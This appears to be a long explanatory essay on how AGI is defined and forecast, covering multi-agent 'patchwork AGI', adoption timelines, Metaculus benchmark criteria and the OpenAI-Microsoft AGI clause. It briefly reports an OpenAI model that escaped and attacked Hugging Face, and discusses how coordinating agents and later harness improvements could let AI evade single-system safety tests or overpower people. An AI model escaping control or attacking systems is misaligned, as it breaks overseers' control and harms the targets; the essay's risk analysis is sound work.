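A group of agents might become general before any of its members does. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), calls this "patchwork AGI". In its example, no single agent can produce a financial report. One agent coordinates the work and combines the results, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trends.

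Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favor such networks, because the most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. When general ability arrives then depends partly on adoption. If connecting agents remains costly, the network stays sparse and general ability comes later. It might also arrive suddenly, when someone introduces a coordinator that is much better at distributing work. They warn that there may be no clear moment of arrival and that people may not recognize it immediately.

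Adding agents doesn't always make a group more capable. Suppose one agent can do 70 of 100 tasks and another can do 50, including 20 that the first can't. If a coordinator always gives each task to an agent that can do it, the group completes 90 tasks. If the coordinator picks agents at random, the group completes 60 on average, fewer than the first agent would alone.

*Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group result better than the best member could achieve alone. By this standard, a perfect coordinator that sends each task to the agent best at it shows no collective intelligence on any single task, because it only matches that agent. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose that a sign of patchwork AGI is a network that routinely solves tasks, across many fields, that none of its agents can solve alone. This criterion could miss a set of specialists large enough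 to do every human job by sending each task to the right one, which most definitions based on work would count as AGI.

Researchers disagree about how much a group of AI systems can add over a single one. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that only diverse groups can reach transformative AI, partly because a single cautious manager might suppress a wild hypothesis before anyone could develop it. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) also favors groups, but concedes that there is no theoretical proof that they are better overall than a single model. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether copies of one language model given different instructions gain much from working together.

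The network may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and gave people only narrow tasks. OpenAI's mathematical agents would not meet this condition, because OpenAI's staff chose the problems.

The human side of the comparison also needs a careful definition. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that human intelligence is already collective, which makes "human scale" hard to define. Even a mathematician who works alone relies on libraries, notation and other people's results.

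### How the unit moves the date

The table shows when two imaginary companies' best models reach human level at three abilities.

| Ability | Company A | Company B | Either company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2026 | 2030 | 2026 |
| Office work | 2031 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Understanding video | 2028 | 2029 | 2028 |
| **All three** | **2031** | **2030** | **2028** |

The milestone arrives in 2030 if one model must have every ability, but in 2028 if different models can supply different abilities. The gap exists only because the companies have different weaknesses. If neither company could master video until 2031, the milestone would arrive that year under both definitions. Developers now train their leading models in broadly similar ways, so the models may share many weaknesses, and combining them may bring the date forward less than it does in this example.

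When forecasting economic effects, the relevant unit is usually all the AI systems an employer can buy, used with the best harness available. An employer who needs a financial report doesn't care whether one model wrote it or five. But somebody has to connect the five models and check the work that passes between them, so a single model that could learn the whole job might spread through the economy faster.

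Unreleased models and later improvements to a harness both matter for risk. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). TNW reports that the same model cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If a harness can improve performance similarly in hacking or weapons design, a model could pass its developer's safety tests and cross a danger threshold months later without any change to the model.

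Networks are harder still to assess, because most safety methods apply to one system at a time. Drexler argues that a hundred services that each do one job on request may be safer than a single agent with all their abilities. But Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of the same model, which would make it easier for them to act together. A forecast of when AI could overpower people therefore has to account for how well separate systems can coordinate, which a test of any single system can't measure.

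## Capability, deployment and effects on society

Whether the AI in a definition is one model or thousands working together, a company can build it years before most people use it. Effects on wages or economic output may take longer still. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages:

- Capability: an AI with the ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Deployment: people use it widely, in ordinary products and daily work.
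- Societal transformation: it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

Computer scientists mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists mostly forecast how much it will transform society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Their forecasts would conflict only if the researcher also expected a major effect on jobs sooner, such as mass unemployment by 2035.

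### Models that the public can't use yet

An AI can reach the capability stage without anyone outside the company knowing. For example, OpenAI hadn't released the model behind its Navier-Stokes proof, although it was stronger than GPT-6 Astra. The delay for Astra was shorter, with OpenAI assessing its hacking abilities weeks before customers could use it. Sarma and colleagues warn that a company could keep an AGI-level system internal for some time for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons.

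Such a delay matters more when progress is fast. METR estimates that the time horizons of recent models have been doubling every 131 days. If that continues, a model six months ahead of the best public one can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long. A forecast that counts any existing model should give an earlier date than one that counts only models on sale, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI does.

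### One view of progress, three dates

Suppose a forecaster expects a company to build an AI at the start of 2030 that can do any office job, and to release it a year later. Employers first give it 1 percent of all office work, and that share grows by half each year. Once AI does half of this work, firms need another five years to reorganize before national productivity figures clearly change.

| What the definition requires | Date |
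|---|---|
| AI can do any office job | 2030 |
| AI does half of all office work | 2040 |
| Productivity figures clearly change | 2045 |

If AI's share of office work doubled every year instead, the last two dates would move to 2036 and 2041, while the first would stay at 2030. Two people who agree completely about the technology can therefore be four years apart on when AI will affect productivity, because they disagree about how quickly employers will adopt it.

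### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the date when AI reaches a given capability hardly matters. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. They expect AGI to have no such clear threshold and no immediate economic effect, because AI affects the economy only as people adopt it. People have to turn models into useful products, train workers, reorganize firms and settle new laws and norms, which took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. They therefore think a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

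Narayanan and Kapoor also object to defining AGI by its effects. They say the work-based definition in OpenAI's charter describes the world rather than an AI system. However capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless society lets it run large experiments on people. They add that nobody will know whether AI could automate real work until firms have adopted it everywhere, so people can recognize AGI only in retrospect.

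This last step goes too far, because a few willing employers could test an AI on whole jobs long before the rest of the economy followed. The surveys of AI researchers avoid part of the problem by asking about feasibility rather than adoption.

Radiology is a better example for their side. In the conference talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recalls the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan doubts this is because radiologists beat AI at some identifiable skill, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. That would also help explain why AI researchers gave such late dates for automating occupations.

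### Electric motors in American factories

The main historical evidence for slow adoption comes from factories. A steam-powered factory typically had one engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that all the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and that a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, but early buyers usually just replaced the steam engine with a motor. At one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts.

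According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900. They had overtaken steam by 1920 and accounted for about 78 percent of capacity in 1929. During this period, engineers gave small groups of machines their own motors, and later gave one to each machine. Manufacturers also improved how they organized their factories.

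The benefits came late. According to figures in Devine, output per hour of work rose 28 percent between 1899 and 1919, while electricity was replacing steam, and 72 percent in the next ten years. Other changes in the 1920s must have contributed, but the timing fits what the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Krugman in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*. Citing the historian Paul David, Brynjolfsson said that large gains came 30 to 40 years after companies began installing motors.

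Electricity in factories therefore also had three dates: 1883 for capability, about 1920 for wide use, and the 1920s for its main effect on productivity. Nearly all of the delay came before motors were common, and manufacturers spent those decades learning how to use electricity. Firms that adopt AI in a year or two may still have to do most of that learning afterward, so fast adoption may not raise productivity quickly.

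### How fast AI is spreading

People can start using AI far more easily than factories could replace the shafts that drove their machines. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launching. Shimabukuro (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that generative AI reached 53 percent of adults in the surveyed countries within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The index also found that 88 percent of organizations use AI in at least one business function, though a company counts even if only its marketing team uses a chatbot.

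The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much work it does. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan notes that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were 25 percent more productive while using AI. At that rate, they would have to use it for 40 percent of their working hours to raise productivity by 10 percent. AI is much better now, so the gain per hour of use may be larger, but the total gain still also depends on the share of hours in which people use it.

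"Widely used" can be as hard to define as "human-level". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a study from about 2024 in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, cites a survey in which about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. A forecast that most doctors would be using AI for medical decisions by 2024 would be correct according to the first study but far off according to the second.

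Narayanan and Kapoor also note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically. They treat this as a sign that AI companies have to work on products as well as capabilities. It is also an example of a developer removing a barrier to adoption very quickly.

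Even the people using AI can misjudge how much it helps. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now long out of date, but the error is a good reason to distrust self-reported productivity figures.

### AI companies as the first adopters

The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, so evidence about cautious hospitals and courts is irrelevant. In its scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own models. Cotra adds that if chipmakers or other suppliers automated too slowly, AI companies could take over their work.

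Evidence from 2026 supports this argument. METR's October estimate suggests that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, while economists surveyed earlier in the year expected only modest US economic growth. AI can thus have a large effect inside one company while its effect on the economy remains small. Adoption by that company may be enough to matter to someone worried about AI that rapidly improves itself.

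Very capable AI might also speed up its own adoption elsewhere. It could learn a firm's routines on the job, as a new employee does, and help managers reorganize the work, which electric motors could not do for mill owners. The AI Futures Project goes further and expects superintelligent AI to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the worst bottlenecks lie outside the technology, so better AI won't remove them. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the downsides of failing to modernize it are obvious. This argument is strong where adoption requires a change in the law or agreement among many organizations, but weaker for a private firm that can reorganize whenever it likes. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep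 following the path of earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. They want early warning of this and are developing tests to identify when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They therefore accept that some capability thresholds are worth watching and object mainly to treating AGI as one of them.

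### Matching the stage to the decision

Most of the definitions in timeline forecasts concern capability, but some depend on what people do with it.

| Definition | Stage |
|---|---|
| HLMI, FAOL, TED-AI, Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Capability |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Capability, in a product on sale |
| OpenAI's charter | Capability or deployment, depending on the reading |
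| Cotra's self-sufficient AI population | Deployment |
| Economic growth of 20 to 30 percent a year | Transformation |

Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI doesn't fit in one row, because some of its conditions concern capability and others transformation.

The stage a forecast refers to affects how people use it. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2024 planning exercises, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

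For safety, Sarma and colleagues recommend acting on evidence of capability, since AI can be dangerous before many people use it. For example, the OpenAI model that escaped and attacked Hugging Face could have done so without any customers. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume AGI is far away should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

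For labor policy, they think governments can respond to observed effects, such as lost jobs. Hinton's advice about radiologists shows the risk of acting on capability alone, because medical schools that followed it would have stopped training people for a growing profession. But early effects can also mislead. The IMF (2025) recounts that industrialization at first raised demand for British weavers and increased their wages, before power looms reduced hand-loom weavers to poverty. A government that waited for wages to fall would have had little time to retrain anyone. It makes more sense to design retraining programs when the capability appears and expand them when job losses begin.

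Sarma and colleagues say that spending on innovation should continue whatever the timeline. This is reasonable for public research, but a company that borrows to build data centers needs enough paying customers before the loans come due. If AI could do any office job in 2030 but didn't do half of all office work until 2040, the company could go bankrupt even if its AGI forecast was correct.

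## Sets of benchmarks as criteria for forecasting questions

People who write forecasting questions about AGI often count it as having arrived once a single AI passes a set of existing tests, because no official statistics measure how general an AI's abilities are. Forecasts about AI's economic effects can eventually resolve using the employment and productivity figures that governments already publish. The two best-known questions that use sets of tests are on Metaculus, and people often quote their medians as dates for "AGI" without mentioning the tests.

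### The two Metaculus questions

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier milestone. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early version of the text, which requires one unified system to do four things:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
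- Score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, like "The cake didn't fit in the tin because it was too big", which take common sense to interpret.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, working from images of the pages. The AI's training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
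- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The game is hard for AI that learns by trial and error because rewards are so rare.

A credible statement from the developer that its system can do all this is enough to resolve the question. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The milestone's date is the day the system and its abilities became public, even if the ruling comes later.

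The second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also requires a single system but has harder tests:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges ask difficult questions and everyone can send text, images and audio.
- Control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent.
- Average at least 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75 percent in every subject.
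- Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, on the first attempt.

Neither list quite matches its stated human standard. The weak AGI tests are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, but three quarters of students score below the 75th percentile on the SAT. The general AI tests are supposed to be possible for "at least some humans", but probably nobody could get 75 percent in all 57 subjects of MMLU.

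### How the dates moved

The table gives the median forecast for each question. The 2020 and 2023 figures come from The Decoder, the October 2022 figures from Hadshar's report on a forecasting tournament, and the rest from Metaculus.

| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
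| January and February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

From January 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast for weak AGI stayed about two years away, even though AI improved greatly. People may have become more pessimistic about AI in general. The forecast date for general AI moved three years later during 2025, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes many experts lengthening their timelines that year before evidence of acceleration accumulated. Another explanation is that nobody was running the tests, so better AI didn't bring the milestone closer.

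The lower quartile of the October 2026 forecast for weak AGI was 23 September 2026, so forecasters gave a 25 percent chance to dates that had already passed. This can be reasonable, because an existing system, such as GPT-6 Astra, could later be ruled to have qualified on the day it became public. Some of that probability may also come from old forecasts that people never updated. Even with four specific tests listed, it was not obvious whether the milestone had been reached.

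### Whether only the Atari game remained

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that AI had met three of the four criteria for weak AGI, with only the Atari game remaining. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

Those are three different models, and the question requires a single model to pass all three tests. A newer model could probably do so. Crediting GPT-3 is also generous, since OpenAI reported that it scored below 80 percent on Winogrande.

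The SAT criterion is a more serious problem for Mollick's claim. Developers train models on a large part of the internet, which contains many SAT exams, and they rarely publish their training data. The training data for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra probably included more than ten exams, but outsiders can't check. AGI Society lists Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, as 97.6 percent, so SAT questions should be trivial for it. Yet Astra may never qualify if the judges apply the training limit strictly.

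The Montezuma's Revenge requirement also remains. The question was still open in October 2026, and no developer appears to have announced that a general-purpose model has explored all 24 rooms of the game. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that working out a game's rules is no longer the main obstacle. But those games are turn-based, whereas Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps.

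*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argued in 2025 that AI had already met the Atari criterion as its author originally intended. Its evidence was that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, eventually completed a simpler game. This is weak support for meeting a criterion about learning from the screen, because Operator got stuck on a ladder when it couldn't see that it was climbing, and succeeded only after a person explained this.

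Forecasters didn't seem to think the game itself was especially hard. On Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), the median date for learning it in under 30 minutes was in early 2026, earlier than any weak AGI median in the table since the start of 2025, even though the time limit is 200 times stricter than in the weak AGI question. A specialized program could meet the 30-minute limit, so the later dates for weak AGI must reflect the other conditions, the need for a single system, or doubts that anyone would try.

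### How sets of tests fail

A test can be discontinued before any AI passes it. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as ambiguous. The weak AGI question can still be resolved because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but whoever resolves it must decide what the judges would have accepted. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute imitation games, while playing a shy teenager, may or may not be enough.

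A test can also remain available without anyone having a reason to run it. Forecasters anticipated this in 2022, in the tournament that Hadshar describes. One team doubted that winning at Montezuma's Revenge would be a "top priority" for the developers of a very capable system. Another warned that the question might never resolve if researchers chose a different game.

Passing an old test may mean less by the time someone runs it. Epoch AI recommends testing how well models learn with somewhat obscure games, so that the models haven't already learned them in training. Montezuma's Revenge is one of the most famous games in AI research, and a model may have been trained on detailed guides to it. Passing would have been good evidence of learning in 2020, but today it could partly reflect memory.

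When a question requires an AI to pass every test in a set, the last test passed determines the resolution date. For general AI, that is probably the model car test, or perhaps the Turing test, since multiple-choice exams and short programming exercises are easy for current models. If it is the model car test, most of what forecasters know about language models won't help them predict the date.

An AI could also pass every test and still not be general. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new capabilities, might resolve the general AI question. Traders in this very small market put the chance that its author won't consider the system that resolves the question AGI at 76 percent. A robot trained on thousands of model kits might be useless in a kitchen, and a high MMLU score doesn't show that an AI could learn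 a new job.

### The written criteria or the forecaster's own idea of AGI

If forecasters ignore the criteria and forecast AGI as they imagine it, the problems with the tests matter less for the median, but then it's unclear what the median measures. On Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the "key factors" that users think could change the date include funding, export controls on chips, a war over Taiwan, regulation and the AI Futures Project's November update. None of the main factors mentions robots, although the robotics test may well be the last to be passed. These factors aren't forecasts, but they suggest that many people have AI progress in general in mind.

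Other forecasters do read the criteria. On the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because the criteria include Montezuma's Revenge and require a unified system. A median that combines both kinds of forecast doesn't reliably estimate the date of either event.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) and 89 experts. Its "advanced AI" question closely resembled Metaculus's general AI question, but replaced the robotics test with one on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Forecasters also gave probabilities for three other milestones, two of them in a survey after the tournament.

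| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One AI passes all four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or has an equally profound effect | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

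Superforecasters gave AI an even chance of passing the four tests by 2060, but only a 13 percent chance of being able to replace human labor by 2070. They evidently didn't treat passing the tests as equivalent to reaching that kind of AGI.

The comparison is imperfect because about 33 superforecasters gave dates for the tests, while 78 answered the later survey. They also gave probabilities, not dates, for the other milestones. In the surveys of AI researchers, asking for dates produced earlier forecasts, but that effect was much smaller than the gap here.

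The tournament's superforecasters also disagreed with Metaculus forecasters in a way that the definitions can't explain. In October 2022, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in 2040, and the superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060. But one tournament team thought its own question was easier for AI to meet than the Metaculus question. If that team was right, the two groups were at least 20 years apart. AI has since advanced faster than the superforecasters expected, and Todd found that they underestimated progress over the past 18 months more than AI experts did.

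### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In December 2024 the AI skeptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet that avoids several of these problems. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The tasks cover three levels of human ability:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, understand a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and master the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
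- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Only six of the ten tasks are below the top level, so AI must manage at least two of the four hardest to reach eight. That is far more than most people could do. But failing one task does not rule out success, so the odds are much better than if all ten were required. If AI has an 80 percent chance of managing each task by the deadline, and the chances are independent, it has an 11 percent chance of managing all ten but a 68 percent chance of managing at least eight.

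A threshold can also be too low. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes a bet that depended on whether at least two listed events would happen by a deadline. The list included a robot that puts away dishes and nearly faultless self-driving cars, but two successes on mathematics or programming tests would have decided the bet. A bet like this is decided once the two easiest items are achieved, so the date when that happens is little evidence of generality.

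Marcus and Brundage also count a task that no developer has tried if AI could do it with modest resources. The suggested limit is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The AI may be adapted to each task, but ten completely separate systems don't qualify. A panel that both men accept makes the decision and can take months to do so.

These rules make an answer likely, but they leave a lot to the judges, who must define "Pulitzer-caliber" and perhaps rule on something no AI has attempted. In January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was an 83 percent chance that Marcus would win. Brundage had accepted odds of ten to one against himself, which normally makes sense only for someone at least 91 percent sure of winning. The disagreement could be about AI, how strict the judges will be, or both.

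### Panels, samples and indexes

An expert panel could replace the list of tests. Panels don't become obsolete as tests do, and experts can consider abilities that nobody thought to list. But the experts may disagree about what AGI is, or have a stake in the answer. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased.

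Using random samples reduces the role of opinion in deciding whether an AI has met a benchmark. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the structure of the proofs task, Marcus and Brundage changed it to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with success required on all 20. Developers can't train a model on specific papers if nobody chooses them until the test. However, 20 is a small sample. An AI that succeeds on 95 percent of such papers would pass the test only 36 percent of the time, while one that succeeds on 86 percent would still pass 5 percent of the time. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that an AI fails less than 1 percent of the time.

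Questions about indexes that combine many tests are the easiest to resolve. Metaculus asked what the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index would be on 31 August 2026, which anyone could look up. An index's maintainers can also add harder tests when models master the old ones. But no score corresponds to AGI, and changing the tests can alter what a score means, so an index is better for tracking progress than for determining when a milestone has been reached.

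A question can be resolvable and meaningful if it uses a sample of new tasks from a kind of work people care about and someone has agreed to run the test on a fixed date. For example, the organizers could promise to select 300 random projects that freelancers complete in 2029, give them to the best available AI in January 2030, and have clients judge the results without knowing who did the work. Forecasters would predict the share that clients accept, so one impossible project would barely affect the result. A small panel would still be useful for settling disputes, such as whether the AI had seen a project before.

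This would measure freelance work rather than AGI in every sense, but a high score would show that AI could do much new paid work. It would be expensive, and the organizers would need to secure funding years in advance. The weak AGI question has no testing date or budget, and Metaculus has scheduled it to stay open until 2200.

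## Who decides that AGI has arrived

Metaculus can leave a disputed question about AGI open for years with few consequences. OpenAI and Microsoft had much more at stake, because for almost seven years part of their business relationship depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. They changed the test for AGI and who would judge it, then removed AGI from the payment terms in April 2026. A little over four months later, OpenAI's president told reporters he thought AGI had arrived.

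### The AGI clause

OpenAI made its first promise that depended on AGI in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would help it rather than compete with it. The rival would benefit, and so would everyone else if less competition left more time for safety work. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, so to keep the promise it would have to rule against its own commercial interest.

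OpenAI made its deal with Microsoft a year later, in July 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company, so it made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". The deal excluded AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built it, and the only public definition was in OpenAI's charter. These terms favored OpenAI, which could in principle end its main partner's commercial rights by announcing that it had built AGI.

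In 2023 the test for AGI reportedly became financial. Willison quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft gained from this change because OpenAI could no longer declare AGI before its technology could generate enough profit to pay investors in full.

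The profit test is a poor measure of intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. A far more capable AI might earn much less if competitors soon offered something similar and drove down the price. The test also refers to the ability to make profits, so someone would have to forecast OpenAI's earnings to decide whether AGI already existed.

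In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration would also matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but OpenAI could still save a lot of money by convincing the panel that it had built AGI. In February 2026, the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not disclose it.

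On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. A declaration of AGI could therefore no longer end the payments early. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's license through 2032 became non-exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

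### Why a contract needs a different definition

A forecaster wants a definition that matches the event readers care about, and can tolerate some ambiguity because the forecast may cover decades anyway. A contract needs a test that gives a yes or no on a particular day. The test also has to be hard to dispute, since one party gains if the answer is yes and the other if it is no. The $100 billion test made some sense as a way to ensure that investors got paid, but a forecast of when OpenAI could earn that much would reveal little about when AI will be able to do what people can.

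Even a short dispute can be expensive. Suppose OpenAI earns $50 billion a year and owes Microsoft 20 percent of it until AGI arrives. Each month the panel's verdict is delayed would cost OpenAI more than $800 million. If the two companies' experts disagreed by two years about when AI met the definition, $20 billion in payments would be in dispute.

A vague trigger can still suit both sides while AGI seems distant. If OpenAI and Microsoft had signed such a deal in 2020, with OpenAI expecting AGI in 2030 and Microsoft expecting it in 2045, OpenAI would have expected to pay for 10 years and Microsoft to collect for 25, so both would have thought they had a good bargain. There is no public evidence that the companies held such different views, but a disagreement like this would help explain why they accepted a clause they later dropped. As AGI gets closer, the same disagreement becomes an argument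 over whether payments are still due.

Fixed dates let the companies plan their finances without agreeing on what AGI is. OpenAI gave "greater predictability" as a reason for the new terms. But the clause was originally meant to keep AGI out of a commercial license, and the new terms no longer do that. Microsoft now keeps its license through 2032 however capable OpenAI's models become.

### The claims of September 2026

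OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, left readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI but added, "I think we're there." He closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

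When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and argues that AGI has become a marketing term. The change in the contract supports that reading, since Brockman could make the claim in September without anyone checking it, whereas before April the expert panel would have reviewed a formal declaration and could have publicly rejected it.

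Brockman didn't commit to a particular model either. 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, reports an interview recorded before the launch, in which Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. His most concrete argument was that Astra can operate a computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets and web pages, often faster than any person. That is an advance in generality, because an AI that can use ordinary software doesn't need a special connection to each program. But it doesn't show that Astra can do most office jobs, because a person who can open every program in an office may still be unable to do most of the jobs there.

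OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been less consistent. In July he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that shortly before Astra's launch he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", which leaves it unclear what threshold he had meant in July. Huxiu counted three answers from OpenAI executives about the company's progress: AGI by the end of the year, 80 percent of the way there, and Brockman's spiritual concept.

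A few days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already declared AGI once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. If he was right the first time, Astra didn't bring about AGI. Huang also has a commercial interest. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. He may still be right, but his opinion is weak evidence without a test that others can apply.

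### Astra against the proposed tests

AGI Society responded a week after the launch by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

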